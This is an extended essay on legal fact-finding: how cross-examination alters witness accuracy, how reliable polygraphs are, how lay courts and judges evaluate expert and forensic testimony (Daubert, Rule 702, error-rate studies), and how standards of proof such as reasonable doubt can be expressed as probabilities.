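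In a 1979 experiment, aggressive questioning helped observers tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. The questioner tried to draw out contradictions and sometimes slipped in a false detail, such as a jacket the culprit had not worn. A witness who agrees that there was a jacket shows that her memory is unreliable, but only someone who knows there was no jacket can recognize the mistake.

### Truthful witnesses who change their answers

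Cross-examination has the worst results with children. In *Disorder in the courtroom?*, Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) review a series of experiments that began in 2003, when Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them four yes-or-no questions about the visit. Eight months after that, an interviewer tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong, with arguments taken mostly from real trials. The interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that she was only saying so because somebody had told her to.

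Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better in a 2006 repeat of the experiment. They changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, but still changed 43% of their correct answers.

Being interviewed twice could explain some of this. In a later study, an interviewer repeated the original questions to some of the children instead of cross-examining them. Their accuracy also fell, but accuracy fell several times more after cross-examination. In another study, a new interviewer asked the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children apparently still remembered what had happened but had given in to the cross-examiner.

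Children in real trials also give in under cross-examination. Researchers who read transcripts of sexual abuse trials found that 75% of the complainants, who were aged 5 to 13, changed some part of their evidence when cross-examined. Nobody knows what really happened in these cases, so some of the changes may have been corrections.

Cross-examination can also make adults' testimony less accurate. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras showed 22 students a video of a theft. Four weeks later, the students were cross-examined on four points by a trainee barrister who knew which answers would help an imaginary client. Nearly three-quarters of the students changed at least one answer, and their overall accuracy fell by 26%.

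Two later online experiments, with 533 adults in all, were more encouraging. Leading questions didn't make answers less accurate, and people were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Questions containing a "not" did cause errors, probably because it is hard to know what "no" means in reply to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" But the participants answered on a computer after a few days, with no barrister pressing them.

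Jurors may make some allowance for bad questioning. Zajac and Hayne gave mock jurors a case in which a child withdrew an allegation of abuse. The withdrawal significantly reduced the conviction rate when the lawyer had questioned her in a way suited to her age, but not when he had bullied or confused her.

### The polygraph

A polygraph examiner tries to detect lies without outside facts. The machine records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. One common form of the test compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. But no bodily response is unique to lying, so a truthful person who is afraid of not being believed may react as a liar does.

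The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that, for people untrained in beating the test, a polygraph examination about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". The studies' median accuracy index was 0.86, which means that if an examiner tested one liar and one truth-teller, the liar would look more deceptive 86% of the time. The reviewers thought accuracy was lower in practice, because most laboratory tests are more controlled than real investigations, and in field studies the examiner often already knows the other evidence. Liars can also learn to alter their responses, for instance by controlling their thoughts.

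Even a fairly accurate test works badly when liars are rare. The National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with a test that had an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the council expected from any real polygraph.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
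| Lenient enough to spare most loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, guilty people are five times as likely to fail as innocent people (a likelihood ratio of 5). If a suspect's probability of guilt was 50% before the test, failing would raise it to 83%. But among these employees, only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The reviewers judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening staff at federal agencies. They accepted that it may deter wrongdoing and produce admissions because people believe it works. That belief can also do harm, as Christopher Tapp's false confession showed.

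### What the questioning adds

Some experiments separate the effect of questioning from the effect of evidence. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 children and coached some of them to lie about it. Of those who lied at first, more told the truth after cross-examination than after a second round of ordinary questions, so Wigmore was right on this point. But cross-examination also led some uncoached children who had told the truth to retract it.

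Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, studied 56 children who had all said that they played certain games with a parent. Some had played them, while the parents of the others had coached them to say so. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the truthful children became less accurate by a corresponding amount, so a change in a child's story did not indicate whether the original story was true.

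Well-chosen questions may work a little better with adults, even without outside evidence. Liars often prepare an account of what they were going to do but not of how they planned it. In one experiment, investigators trained to ask about planning judged 65% of people correctly, compared with 55% for untrained investigators, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit of cross-examination therefore seems to depend on independent evidence, including the account of another witness who has not heard the first. How the questioner uses that evidence also matters a good deal. In the experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, interviewers with identical evidence differed by 29 percentage points in their accuracy at detecting lies, depending on how they had learned to use it. Nobody has measured the effect of the evidence or of the questioning in real trials, where lawyers choose which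 witnesses to attack and how hard. Cross-examination is least likely to expose false testimony in cases such as child sexual abuse, where physical evidence is rare. The lawyer often has little except pressure to test a false accusation, and a truthful child may give in to pressure as readily as a lying one.

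## How can a lay court judge an expert it cannot check?

Courts call expert witnesses to explain matters that judges and jurors don't understand, such as whether a chemical causes cancer or whether a bullet came from a particular gun. When two experts disagree, jurors lack the knowledge to tell which one is right. When only one expert testifies, jurors may not realise there is anything to question. The jury that convicted Sally Clark had heard a respected paediatrician misuse statistics.

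Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, developed lung cancer at 37 and blamed polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals he was exposed to while working on electrical transformers. He had also smoked, and lung cancer ran in his family. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) presents a slightly altered version of the case in which two eminent toxicologists support the electrician, while most scientists doubt that PCBs cause lung cancer in people. Dillon asks how a reader with no training in toxicology is supposed to choose.

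### Five kinds of evidence about experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five things a novice can use to compare two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he admits that a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

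Experts who agree, like witnesses who agree, strengthen a claim only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman points out that even an expert who doesn't follow a colleague blindly adds nothing by agreeing if he would side with the colleague 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Two more FBI examiners agreed, and so did an independent expert appointed by the court. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man. The FBI examiners who checked the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement was worth much less than it seemed.

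Credentials have a similar weakness, because they show mainly that other experts in the field approve of someone. Bias is easier for an outsider to spot. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. (Companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.)

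Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. People who can't predict an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by watching the sky on the day. A juror, however, can't look up how often a witness has been right before.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right things to look for but argues that using them takes expertise. A skilled debater may be more convincing than a real scientist. Scientists also routinely depend on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they depend on it too much. Levy's objection is strongest against the first two kinds of evidence and weaker against track records, at least where the answers eventually become obvious to everyone.

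### Brewer's coin toss

The law professor Scott Brewer reached a bleaker conclusion in 1998. As Dillon explains, Brewer considered four ways for non-experts to decide. They could second-guess the science, but they aren't competent to do so. They could look for lapses in general logic, such as self-contradiction, but few experts make lapses obvious enough for a layperson to catch. They could go by the expert's manner, but that has no particular connection with being right. Or they could rely on credentials, but they have to know which credentials matter, and opposing experts often have equally good ones.

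Brewer concluded that a non-expert choosing between two sincere and about equally well-qualified experts will on average do no better than by tossing a coin. He thought such a verdict was illegitimate even if correct, just as it would be if the court had tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. His remedy was to give the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon objects that nobody can be an expert in every science that comes before a court, and proposes that courts employ a staff of scientists instead.

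*No Need to Toss a Coin* agrees that no single criterion works in every case but rejects the coin toss. This seems right, because Brewer's conclusion holds only when nothing else distinguishes the experts. Often something does, such as what most of their colleagues think, but an adversarial trial tends to hide this. Each side calls the experts who support it, so a view held by nearly every scientist and one held by a handful may each get one witness.

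### The legal filters

American judges decide whether jurors may hear an expert. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify about a lie-detection test based on blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because the test had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. *Admitting Doubt* (2010) describes this approach as outsourcing the decision to scientists. The standard can exclude sound methods because they are new, and it admits unsound older ones if everyone in a small field believes in them.

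In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Lower courts had excluded their experts, who had reanalysed other people's data without publishing the results. The US Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the test in federal courts and that trial judges must assess reliability themselves. It suggested four factors:

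- whether anyone can test the theory or method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- how often it goes wrong, and what standards control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

The families gained nothing from the change, because the appeals court applied the new test and excluded their experts again.

Joiner's case reached the Supreme Court in 1997. His experts relied partly on infant mice that had been injected with massive doses of PCBs and developed a different type of cancer from his. The justices held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), they extended the judge's duty from scientific testimony to all expert testimony. An engineer had inspected a burst tyre by eye and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect because he found too few of the signs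 he associated with misuse. The trial judge excluded his testimony after finding nothing to show that the method was reliable, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts, that the methods be reliable, and that the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods. Before December 2023, many judges treated a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as something for jurors to weigh rather than a reason to exclude the expert. Since then, the rule has stated that the side calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

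Daniel Capra, the rules committee's reporter, describes the history of the change in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). He had found forensic experts overstating their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and he proposed an explicit ban on overstatement. The Department of Justice opposed it, and some committee members feared endless arguments about words such as "definitely". The committee settled for a small change to the rule's wording and added a note advising forensic experts not to claim 100% certainty if their method is subjective. It also advised judges in the note to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

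The early evidence on the amendment is mixed. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, by Mickus, Gray and colleagues for an organisation of defence lawyers, says arguably ten federal appeals courts now enforce the stricter reading. But the consultancy CRA found no material change in how often judges excluded experts on patent damages. A judge can also be too strict. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that an expert who prefers one study to another isn't cherry-picking if he gives a scientifically plausible reason.

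### Judges as scientists

Judges are mostly laypeople in science too, so *Daubert* asks one group of non-experts to protect another. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the four factors. Two of them require some grasp of scientific method. One is falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong by some possible observation, and the other is the error rate. Dillon reports the results:

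| | Judges who called it useful | Judges who clearly understood it | Judges who clearly did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 88% | 6% | 35% |
| Error rate | 91% | 4% | 10% |

One judge said, "I would want to know if the evidence was falsified." Most of the other answers were too vague to classify, and a judge who answers vaguely on the telephone might do better after reading the lawyers' arguments. The survey is also 25 years old. But in a separate experiment, psychologists varied the quality of a study that an expert wanted to present, and serious flaws did not significantly affect whether judges would admit it.

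*Daubert* doesn't seem to have changed much in the long run. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, examined 399 rulings in civil cases and found that judges excluded more experts for about four years after the decision and then fewer. Dillon reports that judges discuss relevance, qualifications and other familiar matters more than error rates and falsifiability. Koehler (2019) calls the *Daubert* guidance "sensible, but vague" and thinks judges should look to the wider scientific community for help.

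### What persuades jurors

In 1996 Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a video of a trial much like Joiner's, with an expert on each side. They varied one expert's credentials and whether he used simple or highly technical language. When his testimony was simple, jurors relied mainly on what he said, and his credentials made little difference. When it was highly technical, he persuaded them more if his credentials were stronger. Relying on credentials is reasonable if they really differ, and judges tell jurors to consider them. But it gives a lawyer with an eminent expert and a weak case a reason to keep the testimony complicated.

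Credentials are also not the same as knowledge. In the experiment in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, mock jurors found an expert who displayed less knowledge to be more likeable and no less credible.

Jurors notice some scientific flaws but miss others. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriella Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case in which an expert described his own study of children's memory. Participants rated the study lower if it had no control group. They didn't rate it lower if the groups differed in some way besides the treatment that could explain the result, or if the person running the study knew what it was supposed to find.

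The *Daubert* opinion suggested cross-examination and opposing evidence as remedies for shaky testimony. But in an experiment Lora Levett and Kovera published in 2008, mock jurors who heard an opposing expert point out the flaws in a study became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, without getting better at telling a good study from a bad one. An opposing expert may therefore damage sound testimony as much as unsound testimony.

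Some scholars defend jurors. Dillon cites Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond, who found no evidence that juries are incompetent to evaluate experts, and other studies show that jurors scrutinise experts rather than simply believing them. Jurors also do about as well as judges, although the results for judges were poor.

### Working for one side

An expert can be sincere and still favour the side that hired him. Saks (2023) cites an experiment in which Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sex offenders. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to believe he was working for either the prosecution or the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard scales used to judge how dangerous they were.

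Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap was up to 0.85 standard deviations on a psychopathy scale that requires judgments about traits such as remorse, but only up to about half that on a scale made up mostly of countable facts, such as age and previous convictions. The bias is probably worse in real cases, because lawyers can also choose an expert who already agrees with them.

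Forensic examiners are open to similar influences. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. It was actually a pair that the expert himself had declared a match about five years earlier. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but a laboratory can easily guard against it by keeping an examiner from learning about the suspect, the other evidence or a colleague's conclusion until he has recorded his own.

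### Testing examiners on known answers

Jurors can't look up an individual expert's track record, but researchers can measure the record of a whole field. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, then score the conclusions without considering how the examiners reached them. An examiner makes a false positive error by declaring a match between samples from different sources, and a false negative error by excluding samples from the same source.

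Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners. Austin Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested 156, using candidate prints found by searching the FBI's database. This makes the test harder, because such searches turn up strangers with unusually similar prints, as one did with Mayfield. Keith Monson and colleagues (2023) gave 173 firearms examiners bullets and cartridge cases to compare.

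| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints from database searches (2025) | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Bullets (2023) | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases (2023) | 0.9% | 1.9% |

In the 2025 study, examiners declared a match for 62.6% of the pairs from the same source and 0.2% of the pairs from different sources. A declared match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 300. This is strong evidence, but it is far from the infallibility that examiners used to claim. Skene (2019) describes an expert who put his error rate at zero.

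### The problem of "inconclusive"

Examiners may also call a comparison inconclusive, and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count these answers. In the firearms study, examiners made 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 20 comparisons, correctly ruled out a match in 961, and called 1,861 inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
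|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 20 ÷ 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 981 | 2.0% |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 ÷ 2,842 | 66% |

The last figure is misleading as a false-positive rate, because an inconclusive answer doesn't implicate anyone. But the first may be too low, because an examiner who is unsure in a test can safely answer "inconclusive", while in a murder investigation he may feel pressure to give a definite answer.

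Likelihood ratios avoid some of this argument by treating each answer as a separate piece of evidence. When bullets came from the same gun, examiners declared a match in 77% of comparisons and called 20% inconclusive. When they came from different guns, the figures were 0.7% and 65%. A declared match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 109. An inconclusive answer was about three times as common when the guns were different, so it is mild evidence in the defendant's favour, though weaker if the laboratory's rules discourage examiners from excluding a gun.

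These studies have other weaknesses. The participants are volunteers who know they are being tested, and many don't finish. In 2023 the statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry calculated that if examiners tend to skip the items they would get wrong, a reported error rate of 0.4% could actually be more than 8%. A small number of examiners also made most of the mistakes in the firearms study, so the average error rate may be a poor guide to how reliable the testifying examiner is.

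Blind testing deals with some of these problems. Houston's crime laboratory slips test cases into its examiners' ordinary work, and in the first 51 firearms cases the examiners made no false matches or exclusions, although about 40% of their findings were inconclusive. These results are some evidence that examiners don't do much worse when they think a case is real, but 51 cases from one well-run laboratory can't establish a low error rate.

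In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told jurors that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The majority thought the studies could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with his gun, but not that only his gun could have made them.

### Bite marks and hair

Bite-mark examiners claim to match an injury to a person's teeth. In one study, about 40 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and were asked whether there was enough evidence to say if each mark was a human bite. They all agreed in only four cases. Skin stretches and swells, so even a perfect examiner might have too little information. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists, judged the method far from valid and advised against spending much money on improving it.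 In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed the method and found insufficient data to support its basic assumptions.

Comparing hairs under a microscope is better than guessing, but examiners greatly overstated what it could show. For decades they implied to juries that a match was close to an identification. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person, and 9 came from someone else. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of old trial transcripts. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) where their testimony had helped the prosecution. Some of those matches may still have been correct, because an examiner can overstate a correct match.

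Judges admitted both kinds of evidence for decades. According to Capra's account of the 2023 amendment, most courts have stuck to precedent even after critical reports from leading scientists. If a judge asks only whether earlier courts accepted a method, those courts may never have tested it either.

### Other ways to hear experts

American federal judges may appoint their own expert, which removes the bias that comes from working for one side. They rarely do so, and in a survey published in 1993 only about a fifth said they ever had. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) suggests that judges overestimate their own ability and so don't see that they need help. In the 1990s, a judge appointed four scientists to assess claims that silicone breast implants caused immune disease. The scientists spent two years on the evidence and found no convincing link. But a neutral expert can still be wrong,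 as Mayfield's was, and jurors may defer to one too readily. Dillon cites an experiment in which mock jurors paid closer attention to experts called by the opposing sides than to one appointed by the court.

Australian judges often hear the experts together, a practice that lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. The judge then leads a discussion in which they give evidence and can question each other. This helps with Goldman's first kind of evidence, because an expert has to answer objections from someone who understands the subject. Judges generally like it and say it saves time, but nobody has shown that it leads to more accurate decisions, and a confident expert may dominate a more careful one.

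Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, would abandon *Daubert* because it requires laypeople to make judgments that only experts can make. Under his rule, jurors in Joiner's case would decide whether the relevant expert community believes that PCBs cause lung cancer, rather than whether PCBs actually do. Jurors are better equipped to answer that question, and it would stop a trial from making a lopsided scientific debate look evenly balanced. A consensus is sometimes wrong, but jurors are unlikely to recognise when it is.

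The rule helps less when the science is too new for a consensus to exist. It also requires someone to decide which community's consensus counts. Evans wants judges to keep holding pretrial hearings and use the state of the consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves. Caudill (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus*, also gives the task to judges.

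A judge who asked only forensic dentists about bite-mark evidence would probably have found a consensus in favour, since people seldom join a profession whose methods they think worthless. Goldman warned that a whole field can share a bias that outsiders will struggle to detect. But a judge can ask, without understanding dentistry, whether a field has tested its members on samples with known answers and how often they were wrong.

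## How sure must a fact-finder be?

Just after midnight in Washington, D.C., three young men pushed a woman down and stole her purse. About a month later she identified a boy from photographs, and at his trial she rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The prosecution had no other evidence. The trial court found him guilty, but in 2004 an appeals court reversed the decision by two votes to one. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), the majority relied partly on an old survey of judges and thought few if any of them would have accepted an 80% probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify that standard "a search for fool's gold".

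The majority mistook the woman's confidence for the probability that the boy was guilty. But the judges still had to decide how strong the evidence needed to be, which depends on what the court will do to the person if it accepts the evidence.

### From a police stop to a conviction

American law has several standards of proof, each permitting a different decision. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, asked federal judges to express nine legal standards as percentages, and more than 150 answered for each standard. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts.

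| Standard | What it permits | Judges' average, 1981 | Judges' average, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop, or a pat-down for weapons | 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Judgment in most civil suits | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Graver civil decisions, such as ending a parent's rights | 75% | 73% |
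| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 90% |

Preponderance means the claim is more likely true than false. Probable cause requires less, despite its name, although the judges in the later survey put the two standards less than five percentage points apart. They also disagreed widely about the lower standards. Their answers for reasonable suspicion had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for reasonable doubt, so whether a police stop was legal may depend a good deal on which judge reviews it.

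Because the standards differ, two courts can reach opposite results about the same event without contradicting each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of O. J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted of murder in 1995 and a civil jury later held responsible for the killing. (The civil jury also heard Simpson testify, which he had not done at the criminal trial.)

Other countries describe the criminal standard differently. English judges tell jurors to convict only if the prosecution has made them "sure" of guilt. French judges must have an *intime conviction* (a deep personal conviction), which the French Ministry of Justice translates as "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020).

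### Deriving the threshold

If a standard of proof is a probability, the costs of the two possible errors determine where it should be. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, *C* the cost of a false conviction and *A* the cost of a false acquittal. A juror who convicts risks a false conviction with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If she acquits, the expected cost is *pA*. Convicting is the less costly choice when:

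*pA > (1 − p)C*

Adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *C + A* gives:

*p > C / (C + A)*

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, very close to the judges' average. People disagree about the ratio, and anyone who expects freed criminals to hurt many more people will want a lower one.

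We can also use the judges' percentages to infer how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A 73% threshold for clear and convincing evidence implies that wrongly deciding against a parent is nearly three times as bad as wrongly deciding in the parent's favour. A 42% threshold for a brief stop implies that missing an offender is about 1.4 times as bad as stopping an innocent person.

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court compared the harms of the two possible errors in much this way. New York allowed judges to end parents' rights permanently on a preponderance of the evidence. The majority thought that wrongly ending those rights would deprive the parents of any chance of a home with their child, while wrongly preserving them would leave the child in care but possibly still adoptable later. It therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenters also weighed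 the interests of parents and child, but thought New York had balanced them properly. McCauliff points out that a higher standard protects parents only if the judge applying it understands what it means.

The formula may give similar thresholds for murder and petty theft. A false conviction and a false acquittal are both worse for murder, so the ratio between them may not change much. When the sociologist Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges about 14 crimes around 1970, the judges gave nearly the same percentage for all of them.

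### Blackstone's ratio and the number of errors

With a 91% threshold, courts may free more or fewer than ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict, depending on the mix of cases. Suppose 1,000 defendants come to trial, and the evidence makes each of them either 95% or 40% likely to be guilty. If jurors judge these probabilities perfectly, they convict everyone in the first group and acquit everyone in the second. The table compares a courthouse with 800 strong cases and 200 weak ones to a courthouse with 200 strong cases and 800 weak ones.

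| | 800 strong cases, 200 weak | 200 strong cases, 800 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 840 | 510 |
| Innocent people convicted | 40 | 10 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 80 | 320 |
| Guilty acquitted for each innocent convicted | 2 | 32 |

Jurors in both courthouses apply the same threshold correctly, but the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions is 16 times as high in one as in the other, entirely because prosecutors bring different cases. To get exactly ten false acquittals for each false conviction, a legislature would have to keep changing the threshold as the cases changed.

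A high threshold also increases the total number of mistakes. A threshold of 50% minimises the expected total, whatever the mix of cases, because the fact-finder then always chooses the more probable answer. Criminal courts accept more errors overall to convict fewer innocent people.

### What people mean by reasonable doubt

The judges' figures averaged 90%, but there was some disagreement. Of the 171 federal judges who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 said 100%. One explained that any reasonable doubt means the prosecution has failed. Judge Jack Weinstein objected that courts requiring absolute certainty would acquit every guilty defendant. When he surveyed the judges of his own court in New York, their figures ranged from 76% to 95%.

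Jurors seem to require less certainty. In the study by Simon and Mahan, 69 jurors put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 7.9 out of 10 on average and preponderance of the evidence at 7.3, so they barely distinguished the criminal standard from the civil one. In a 1996 study, 480 adults serving on mock juries put the prosecution's burden at 61%.

People may not apply the threshold they give in a survey, so *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025) inferred thresholds from decisions. Each of 5,468 people read a short scenario with evidence of a stated strength, between 20% and 100%, and made a yes-or-no decision. The table shows how strong participants thought the evidence was at the point where half of them said yes.

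| Instruction | Legal scenarios | Other scenarios, such as medical or financial ones |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 83% | 66% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 52% |
| None | 55% | 36% |

Under the formula, a threshold of 83% treats a false conviction as about five times as bad as a false acquittal, which is half of Blackstone's ratio. But the formula doesn't fully explain these decisions, because people remained stricter in legal scenarios even when the researchers made the outcomes equally bad.

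### Whether the instruction matters

American appeals courts often advise trial judges not to explain reasonable doubt to jurors at all, according to *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*. The evidence that wording affects verdicts is mixed. In a 1985 experiment by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, changing the legal definition of the standard made no difference, but people told to require a higher probability (51%, 71% or 91%) returned fewer verdicts against the defendant. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviewed research on the three trial standards and found the same pattern.

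Some wording does seem to matter. Cicchini and White (2016) gave 300 people a summary of a criminal case. Of those who received a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, 16% convicted, compared with 29.6% of those told only to search for the truth. A juror looking for the truth may settle for the more likely account. Some trial judges add language about searching for the truth to an instruction on reasonable doubt. Most appeals courts disapprove of this but assume that it does no harm, according to *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*.

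Colorado courts are now dealing with a dispute over a smaller change, a revised model instruction that refers to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* tested the wording on 896 mock jurors. Adding it made them significantly more confident of guilt, and over a third of those asked thought it gave the defence something to prove. The instruction also produced the highest share of guilty verdicts of the five tested, though that difference may be due to chance. The Supreme Court of Colorado agreed to review the instruction in *Alexis Teran-Sanchez v. The People of the State of Colorado* (2025). In June 2026 a divided panel of the state's appeals court again upheld the wording, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Court of Appeals opinions for June 18, 2026* (2026).

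If numbers work better than words, judges could tell jurors to convict only when they are at least 91% sure of guilt. Judge Richard Posner doubted that this would help jurors. He was probably right about most cases, because testimony doesn't usually give jurors a percentage to compare with 91%. Laurence Tribe, who criticized "trial by mathematics", worried instead that jurors would convict more readily if they were told how much risk of error to accept. A number would at least make it harder for jurors to confuse the criminal standard with the civil one.

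### Gatecrashers, buses and prisoners

Three imaginary cases suggest that a high probability is not enough for proof:

- **Gatecrashers.** A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, who is 50.1% likely not to have paid.
- **The blue bus.** A bus injures a woman who can't tell what colour it was. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, and she sues it.
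- **The prison yard.** Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 join in killing a guard and one takes no part. Nobody can tell which one. The state charges a prisoner, who is 99% likely to be guilty.

Each probability is above the usual threshold, but most people think the court should find for the defendant. The prison yard is the hardest case for the cost formula. If the state tried all 100 prisoners, convicting them all would produce one false conviction and acquitting them all would produce 99 false acquittals, so by Blackstone's ratio the court should convict them all.

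The blue bus example resembles a real Massachusetts case from 1945. Courts have sometimes relied on statistics in similar situations. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), nobody could tell which of several companies had made a drug that harmed the plaintiff, so California's highest court used their market shares to assign liability. Dividing liability this way is fairer than making Blue Bus pay for every accident in town involving an unidentified bus, including the 20% its competitor probably caused.

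### What the statistics are missing

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare the bus statistics with an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable. A court would readily accept her testimony that the bus was blue. They explain the contrast by sensitivity. A fact-finder's belief is sensitive if the fact-finder would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever bus hit the woman. Similarly, the prisoner who took no part would face exactly the same evidence as the other 99.

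Sensitivity also explains why some American courts have upheld convictions based almost entirely on a DNA match found by searching a database. If the defendant hadn't left the DNA, it would almost certainly not have matched his. Michael Pardo prefers to require safety, which means that the fact-finder could not easily have been wrong, but Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt that safety has the value he claims.

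Explaining people's reluctance doesn't justify it. A court that accepts a witness who is 70% reliable but rejects statistical evidence that is 80% reliable will make more mistakes, and it is hard to see why a defendant should prefer that. Enoch and his colleagues accept this point in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* and warn against "knowledge-fetishism", valuing knowledge in court for its own sake.

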